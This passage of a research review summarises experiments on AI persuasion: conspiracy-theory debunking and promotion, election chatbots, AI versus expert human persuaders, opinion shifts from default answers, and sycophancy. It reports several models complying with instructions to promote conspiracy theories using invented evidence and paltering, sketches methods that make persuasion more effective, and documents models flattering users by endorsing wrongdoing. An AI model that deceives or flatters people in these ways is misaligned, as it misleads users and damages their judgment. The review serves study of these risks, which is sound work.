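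The corrections that followed lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues say this more than undid the damage. But people who had heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, so the misleading conversation may still have had some effect. The correction also came immediately, from a model that had the full transcript of that conversation. People misled by a chatbot at home can't expect that, and the researchers did not test whether a correction works as well after someone has believed the theory for a month.

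### Whether truth has an advantage

These results suggest that claims that look factual can persuade people whether or not they are true. Few people can check a dozen claims during a five- or ten-minute conversation. Any advantage for true claims may have to come from the model, from what people do afterward, or from both.

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories as false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment. The model's arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments in favour now raised it by only 4.6 points.

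Part of the reason is that the model abandoned its task in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory. It often began by giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only about two-thirds of the standard model's. The comparison with the second experiment involves separately recruited people, who were about 11 years younger on average. Within the third experiment, though, random assignment supports the conclusion that the case in favour was weaker.

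A model can mislead people with accurate statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. Checking individual claims will therefore miss some of the deception, because accurate claims can still lead users to a false conclusion.

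The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Its 1,272 participants talked to one of them. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote the theory:

| Model | Tried to promote it | Change in belief | Share of claims rated false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
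| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and in about one conversation in six it openly refused. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists such requests, but the other three models complied. Gemini made the highest share of false claims but had the smallest effect of the three. A comparison of only three models may mean little, but it gives no sign that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

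People showed a clearer preference for accuracy in what they were willing to post. Before and after the conversation, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase quite reached significance. Gemini produced no significant change. In conversations where the models followed instructions, arguments against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguments for it.

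This difference was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's position. People who still half believe a theory may have learned enough to worry about looking foolish, and people who now find it plausible may be too unsure to say so in public. If people behaved like this online, false beliefs would spread more slowly than the shifts in private belief suggest. But the posts were imaginary, and people can also tell a friend about a theory without posting anything.

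### How much a fall of 20% matters

Belief fell by about 20%, but most participants still believed their conspiracy theory afterwards. In the first of the 2024 experiments, the treated group began at about 84 on the scale and ended at about 66, still on the "true" side of the midpoint. About 27% of them fell below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the comparison group. In the COVID-19 experiment, only 12% of people who knew they were talking to an AI fell below it. These are still good results for one short conversation about a belief people had defended in writing minutes earlier.

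The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid online study. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many committed believers would choose to talk to a chatbot about their theory, and they have not tested people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 43% of paid participants in the AI condition and 48% in the expert condition did not finish. If none of the people who left had changed their minds, the average fall in conspiracy belief would have been between 5 and 6 points instead of 10. That estimate is pessimistic, because some of them may have left before the conversation began and this panel is known for inattentive participants.

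Finally, these studies rely on self-reported belief, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). Rabb and colleagues address this best. They told a third group only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, which made the desired response obvious but gave no reasons to change. The full conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did. The blunt warning may also have made some people defiant, which would hide a demand effect, but a wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to explain most of the change, especially a month or two later.

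There is some evidence that these conversations change more than the belief itself. In the same study, the conversation did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall, but it raised ratings among the 266 people who had rated Jews unfavourably at the start by 7.3 points more than the comparison conversation did. In the 2024 experiments, people became more willing to unfollow accounts that promote their theory and to argue with or ignore other believers, but they were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it.

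Those results measure intentions. Costello and colleagues also tried to measure an actual choice by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asking the person whether they wanted to sign it. The attempt failed because only about half of the petitions really opposed the theory, according to other people who read 404 of them. For example, a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens was asked to sign a demand for more openness about aliens.

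## Political persuasion by chatbots, and the comparison with people

A chatbot that debunks a conspiracy theory is usually right about the facts. In politics, well-informed people disagree, and a campaign will tell its chatbot to argue for whatever the campaign wants. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a paper on how much models instructed to persuade can change people's political views. A third paper, from 2026, compared the models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters.

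### Two chatbots, two candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, report experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, with one candidate at each end. They then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two, and rated their preference again. The table shows the difference between the two groups' final ratings, and how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the rival.

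| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap in stated vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The 10-point gap in Canada is the difference between two groups whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates, not the effect of a conversation on the average voter. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points in Canada and about 1.5 in the United States. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate had more room to move towards that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

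The same caution applies to the number of people who changed their vote. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, says that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States. The candidates' net gains were smaller. In Canada, the share choosing Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot, and the share choosing Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after one with the standard version of the pro-Poilievre chatbot. In the United States, the gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

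The American chatbots also seem to have encouraged their candidate's supporters to vote. Supporters of either candidate rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher after talking to their own side's chatbot than to the other side's. In Canada there was no significant difference. Canadians who had first put their chances of voting below 100% raised them by more than 5 points after talking to their own side's chatbot, but Carney supporters who had started at 100% lowered theirs slightly. This pattern looks at least partly like regression to the mean, which is how Lin and colleagues explain a similar fall in Poland.

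An experiment on a less familiar question produced much larger effects. Before Massachusetts voted on whether to legalize certain psychedelic drugs, the researchers randomly assigned 193 people without extreme views to a chatbot arguing for legalization or one arguing against it. Support for the measure then differed by 22.7 points between the two groups. The groups also differed by 8.9 points on legalizing drugs in general and by 5.3 on synthetic drugs, but not significantly on cannabis, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about it. Americans probably know less about psychedelics policy than about Donald Trump, so a few minutes of argument would add more to what they know.

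Instructing some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence reduced the gap in candidate preference from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing the personalization made no detectable difference in Poland.

According to Rand, most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) call this concerning in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their remark that inaccuracies can spread "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Rand thinks the models probably reflect their training data, because studies have found that right-leaning content online tends to be less accurate. That is plausible, but a model defending a candidate may also repeat that candidate's own claims, and the difference in accuracy alone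 is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the *Science* paper, covers many more questions than which candidate to support. Its 76,977 British participants discussed 707 political positions with 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had a treatment effect of 9.4 points. This is the effect of a single chatbot, so the comparable figure from the Canadian and Polish elections is about 5 points, not 10.

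Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, its persuasive effect grew by 1.6 points. But among models that companies had trained for conversation by their own methods, size made no clear difference. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be about the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

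The researchers made models more persuasive by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models and about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones. The effect of a small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without much money or computing power could build a persuasive chatbot, whatever safeguards large companies put on theirs. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable benefit.

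Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties the argument to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences and views.

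Giving the model information about the participant, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and that interaction did not clearly help either. The second finding conflicts with the British results, in which a conversation with GPT-4o had 2.9 points more effect than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. The British experiments were large enough to detect differences that a smaller study could easily miss.

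### More claims, more errors

The conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more checkable claims, which the researchers call information density. Across the eight sets of instructions, they estimate that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in information density account for 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

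Chatbots that gave more information were often less accurate. The researchers had a model with web access rate the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% with instructions to concentrate on facts and 78% with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, in one experiment, the figures were 56% and 70%. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

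This doesn't show that the false claims caused the persuasion. A version of Llama that the researchers told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to give facts. But that is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The data from all the conditions together are better evidence. Inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts probably runs out of true ones.

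### Against canvassers and champions

If persuasion depends on supplying a lot of information, a model should beat even a very good human, who has to remember and type each fact. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by several of the same researchers, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged text messages with a partner about a British policy, or in the last study about a charity, without being told whether the partner was a person or a machine. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

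The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders and motivated them with a £1,000 prize for the best performer in each group. They found talented amateurs by running a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and inviting the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

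| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a neutral chat | The models' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers picked at random | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

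The last row comes from a second study, in which 43 of the debaters returned and used a coaching tool for about eight hours. They could practise against the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved by about a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

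No individual persuader did better than the models either. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in the first two studies. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. A few more participants dropped out of the human conversations in those two studies, but the models stayed ahead when the researchers used Lee bounds to account for this.

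### Slowing the model down

In the first study, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once. To test whether these differences explained the gap, the researchers made some of the models in the second study write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit. So the researchers adjusted each model's target every day to correct its average so far:

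new target = (desired average − share of conversations completed × average so far) / (1 − share completed)

Suppose the desired average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 57 after half of its conversations. Its target for the remaining half is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51.

With these limits on length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, though it could plausibly be as large as about 1.7 points in either direction. In the same study, the effect of unrestricted models was 4.2 points larger than that of restricted ones. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from writing a lot very quickly, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

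The researchers think persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Participants rated the restricted models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from them, and these two ratings fell nearly twice as far as the ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Participants seemed unable to judge the quality of the claims, since the share that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up.

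The comparison between coached debaters and restricted models fits this explanation badly. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended with between four and five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims but were no more persuasive. The coached debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose ones that answered the other person's doubts. Making more claims may help partly by raising the chance that one will suit the listener, as the researchers also suggest.

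### Persuading people to give money

The last study measured donations, because giving an opinion on a survey costs participants nothing. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to a model about a neutral topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £820,000 for the charity. The researchers told the persuading model to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

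Compared with the neutral conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct comparison is more reliable, and puts the model's effect 11 to 18 pence above the canvassers'. Most of the difference came from larger donations by people who would have given anyway.

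This result makes a demand effect less likely, but the stakes were small, and the canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium. They usually speak to people in person, and here they could not start typing until the other person had replied.

### Arguing back less

The second explanation for the models' advantage is that people resist persuasion less when they believe it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial opinion. People who thought their partner was a machine argued back less and changed their minds more.

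Participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. This matters because arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe. Someone who replies "Yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" strengthens her own case for morning exercise. A slanted writing assistant may have the opposite effect, leading people to persuade themselves by writing the other side's arguments.

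The link between arguing less and changing one's mind more doesn't by itself show that the first causes the second, because people who already find a case convincing have less reason to argue with it. Three further tests make the causal explanation more credible. People argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when people had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When people read a message they couldn't answer, the AI label gave no advantage.

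The debunking experiments found no such advantage for the AI label. Boissin and colleagues compared it with an expert label, and an expert may seem as unlikely as a machine to change their mind. Distrust may also matter more in politics than in advice about when to exercise. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that distrust made a model less persuasive even when it argued for the consensus view among economists.

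People can also decline to argue without being convinced. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study of 482 American adults who made a choice in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI reply that agreed with their reasoning made them more confident. One that disagreed did not significantly lower their confidence, and they were more likely to describe the AI as machine-like. But the study tested only a single reply about a personal matter, which gave the AI much less opportunity to persuade than a ten-minute conversation would.

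Both explanations could apply to the contest with the debaters. Participants did not know what their partner was, but 294 words arriving in under a second must have given many of them a clue that it was a machine. The restricted models seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, so people may have argued back more as well as receiving fewer facts. Slow, short messages also leave more time to think of objections. A study could measure how much of the models' lead over the debaters depends on the listener's reluctance to argue by showing people the same messages at the same speed and varying only whether they thought a machine had written them.

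### How much remains

In the British experiments with 707 issues, the researchers questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In two sets of conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports retention of 36% and 42%. A 9-point effect would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. (Rand told AFP that "around half" remained in Britain, which is somewhat generous.)

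For the American election experiment, he said that a third remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated retention much as Rabb and colleagues did, from how well people's immediate changes predicted their later ones:

later rating − first rating = a + b × (second rating − first rating) + c × first rating

If b is 1, the whole change lasted, and if b is 0, none of it did. The researchers chose this method because a direct comparison of the two groups would often miss a small remaining effect. In their simulations, the direct comparison detected an effect in 41% of the scenarios and the new method in 85%.

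However, the simulations assume that the conversation caused all the movement between the first two ratings. Random variation in the second rating would make b too low. Some people may also have changed their minds only because the survey made them think about the candidates. If that change lasted, it would raise b even though the chatbot did not cause it. The direct comparison has neither problem, so it is worth reporting even when it is imprecise.

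The longest follow-up was in the contest with human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About 14% of the models' effect remained, and their lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity study, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants donated.

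These figures are well below those for conspiracy theories, where between half and nearly all of the effect remained after one or two months. Part of the difference may be that people keep hearing both sides of a political question, while few who give up a theory about the moon landing keep hearing arguments for it. Still, some of the effect of a single conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, remained months later.

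### From a paid survey to an election

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the models are persuasive but argues that turning this into real influence may be harder. The participants had signed up for a paid study and set aside the time. Those in the 707-issue experiments did show some willingness to talk, staying for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two and still been paid. But a voter can ignore a message from a campaign's chatbot, and many presumably will.

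The election experiments also measured what people said they would do, and Rand points out that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so some may have been on their guard and others may have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

Each participant in the Canadian experiment talked with only one chatbot, either Carney's or Poilievre's. If both campaigns reached the same number of equally open-minded voters, their effects would largely cancel out, as they do in the average for the whole Canadian sample. Suppose instead that each conversation moves a voter 5 points toward the chatbot's candidate, and that one campaign gets 4% of voters to talk to its chatbot while the other gets 2%. The average preference then moves by (0.04 − 0.02) × 5 = 0.1 points toward the first campaign's candidate. In this hypothetical example,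 getting more people to take part would help a campaign more than making its chatbot slightly more convincing.

The effect also depends on what the conversation replaces. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that chatbot use should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Most of these experiments compare a political argument with a chat about something neutral. Someone who would otherwise have read a campaign leaflet or argued with a relative would also have encountered some persuasion, perhaps no more accurate than the chatbot's. For that person, the chatbot's added effect is only the difference between its influence and that of the leaflet or relative.

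## Opinion shifts from ordinary answers that were not meant to persuade

Most people who consult a chatbot ask ordinary questions, such as what happened in a strike a century ago, what ranked-choice voting is, or whether they owe a friend an apology. They receive a default output, which nobody has told the model to slant. Researchers have studied these answers less than answers from models instructed to persuade. The opinion shifts they find on political questions are small, and it is often unclear whether they are for the worse.

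### A slant in a history summary

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people's opinions depend on where they read about the past. The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read either Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front for university courses on the history and culture of students of colour.

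After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

For the default summaries, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher. For two slanted versions, they first gave the model a set of liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in tone, framing and emphasis.

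| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

An effect of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would give a more liberal answer than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise. With four groups of equal size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.27.

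The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 0.2 points each, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that a conservative instruction may work against the model's own leaning. But compared with the default summaries, the conservative instruction made a bigger difference (readers ended up 0.21 points lower) than the liberal one (0.10 points higher).

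The default summaries had no detectable effect within any of the three ideological groups. Shu and colleagues report moderate statistical support for no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with their main result, since an effect can't be zero in every group and positive overall. It seems more likely that opinions shifted across all three groups, but too little to detect in any one of them.

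Wikipedia also can't be assumed to be a neutral baseline, since the same result would appear if GPT-4o's summaries were balanced and Wikipedia's leaned to the right. But supplementary tests make a slant in the model more plausible. GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, in a liberal way even when the researchers did not ask it to write as a historian.

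The model's clearer writing may have contributed too. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI-generated summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia or blog posts by experts. Readers who learn more about why the strikers walked out might sympathise with them more, whatever the summary's slant.

The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, they suspected that summaries of well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would not shift attitudes in the same way. So the result may apply mainly to subjects that readers know little about beyond what the answer tells them.

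### Deliberation as a standard of comparison

Readers became slightly more liberal, but this does not show whether the summaries misled them. Perhaps anyone who learned about the strike would favour strikes a little more. To judge that, we would need an estimate of how people's opinions would change if they had time and good information. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this estimate.

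The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue after considering it properly. Organisers first survey a random, representative sample of citizens. They then give the participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they repeat the survey. The change in the average answer is an estimate of how the wider public's opinion would move after the same process.

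Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Of these proposals, 29 concerned taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and included a wealth tax and faster expansion of offshore wind. The other 36 came from a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, for example whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

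For the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic and then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. A computer randomly assigned each person a model and a topic, and assigned about three-quarters of them to discuss the topic and the rest to talk about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals again.

The travel group matters more than usual here, because simply talking to a chatbot might change someone's mind about how chatbots should behave.

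The researchers' only instruction to the models discussing policy was not to reveal their name or maker, so the outputs were close to default. They encouraged participants to explore their own views, as they might if they were curious about the topic, and supplied an editable opening message asking the model to be a discussion partner. That request may have made the replies more even-handed than if participants had bluntly asked, for example, whether a wealth tax is a good idea. On average, the conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

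### Individual movement and net movement

In the groups that discussed policy, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, on a 0-to-10 scale. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The average changes ignore direction, so they include the variation that appears whenever people answer a question twice. They were still significantly larger than in the travel group, though modest compared with the changes produced by models instructed to persuade.

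Net movement, the change in the average rating, can be much smaller because rises and falls cancel out. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after talking to a model with the average change in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls tended to gain more in the chatbot conversations, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). This correlation also held within groups of participants defined by party or initial attitude.

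The travel group showed no evidence of a correlation (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that the discussion itself produced the pattern, but the travel group was about a third as large, so a real correlation would have been harder to detect. Testing whether the two groups' correlations differed would have been more convincing.

A correlation also does not show whether the two sets of shifts were in the same direction or similar in size. If support for three proposals rose by 1, 2 and 3 points in a deliberative poll but changed by −3, −2 and −1 points after chatbot conversations, the correlation would be perfect even though the chatbots moved opinion in the opposite direction on every proposal. Hewitt and colleagues point out that random error in both sets of data weakens the measured correlation, so the true correlation is probably stronger. Even so, a positive correlation is compatible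 with a slant on particular questions, including one like the slant in the history summaries.

### Similar effects from six models

Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how models from six competing companies shifted people's opinions, even though some of the companies advertise different political outlooks. They tested each of the 12 topics separately, and only emissions targets produced a significant result (p = 0.01). With 12 tests, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine, and this one was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

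Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between models on a single topic. Its finding of no difference is stronger evidence against large differences than against small ones, and it doesn't show that the models are interchangeable. The researchers describe the evidence as a snapshot.

Still, the similarity fits earlier work they cite, which found that models' political biases are highly correlated. People rated DeepSeek's replies as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5's lower on most of these counts, but this made no clear difference to how their opinions moved.

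### Moving together without moving closer

In the original deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers had not planned this comparison.

This is compatible with the correlation. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal 7 and Republicans rate it 4. If both groups' ratings rise by half a point, so does the average, and the gap stays at 3. If only Republicans' ratings rise, by a full point, the average still rises by about half a point if the groups are similar in size, but the gap falls to 2.

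The evidence on the overall spread of opinion is less certain. The standard deviation of the ratings rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was significant compared with participants' own earlier answers but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is too early to say that talking to a chatbot moves people's opinions further apart.

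Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the rise, if real, may have occurred because the models told people what they wanted to hear, but the researchers did not test this. Another possibility is that people who started in the middle because they knew little about a proposal formed a view after ten minutes, some for it and some against, which would spread the ratings out. Unlike deliberation, a chatbot conversation also does not put people in contact with others who hold the opposite view and have their own reasons for it.

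### Whether resembling deliberation makes an influence good

Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for treating deliberative polls as a standard. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that a procedure is fair. Participants learn facts and hear considerations they would otherwise have missed. If participants change their minds, they do so mainly because of reasons they accept, so the process respects their autonomy. Hewitt and colleagues argue that an influence resembling a deliberative poll is, on the face of it, more desirable than one that doesn't.

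These are virtues of the process, but the benchmark compares outcomes. A chatbot that invented evidence could produce the same average opinion as a weekend of honest discussion. Participants rated how accurate the replies seemed, but the experiments on political persuasion and conspiracy theories give little reason to trust such ratings. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that very different mechanisms can produce similar shifts, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. Such training could teach a model to reproduce the poll results without making its conversations more like deliberation.

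They also accept that the standard is open to dispute. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The ideal behind deliberative polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might also influence people for the better by giving them information the deliberators never heard, and it would be wrong to score it lower for that.

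I think the benchmark works best as an alarm.

When a model and a deliberative poll shift opinions on a proposal in opposite directions, researchers can examine the specific conversation. Hewitt and colleagues single out cases where the difference would benefit the company that made the model. Such cases are easy to imagine among 36 proposals about how chatbots should behave.

### Replies that take the user's side

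Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. It differs from a political slant because its direction depends on the user. If a model told both supporters and opponents of gun control that they were right, it might make both groups' views more extreme without changing the average opinion.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first collected replies from 11 models to requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

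The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The comparison with humans is a little unfair because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, which set human endorsement at zero. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would have scored above zero, though probably not as high as 51%.

In three experiments, Cheng and colleagues then randomly assigned people to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of the user's behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from Reddit. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how far the endorsing replies shifted ratings on a 7-point scale, compared with the disapproving ones.

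| Situation | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, named source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends meant things like apologising or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them, but a full-point shift in how much people felt they were in the right is still large for one conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

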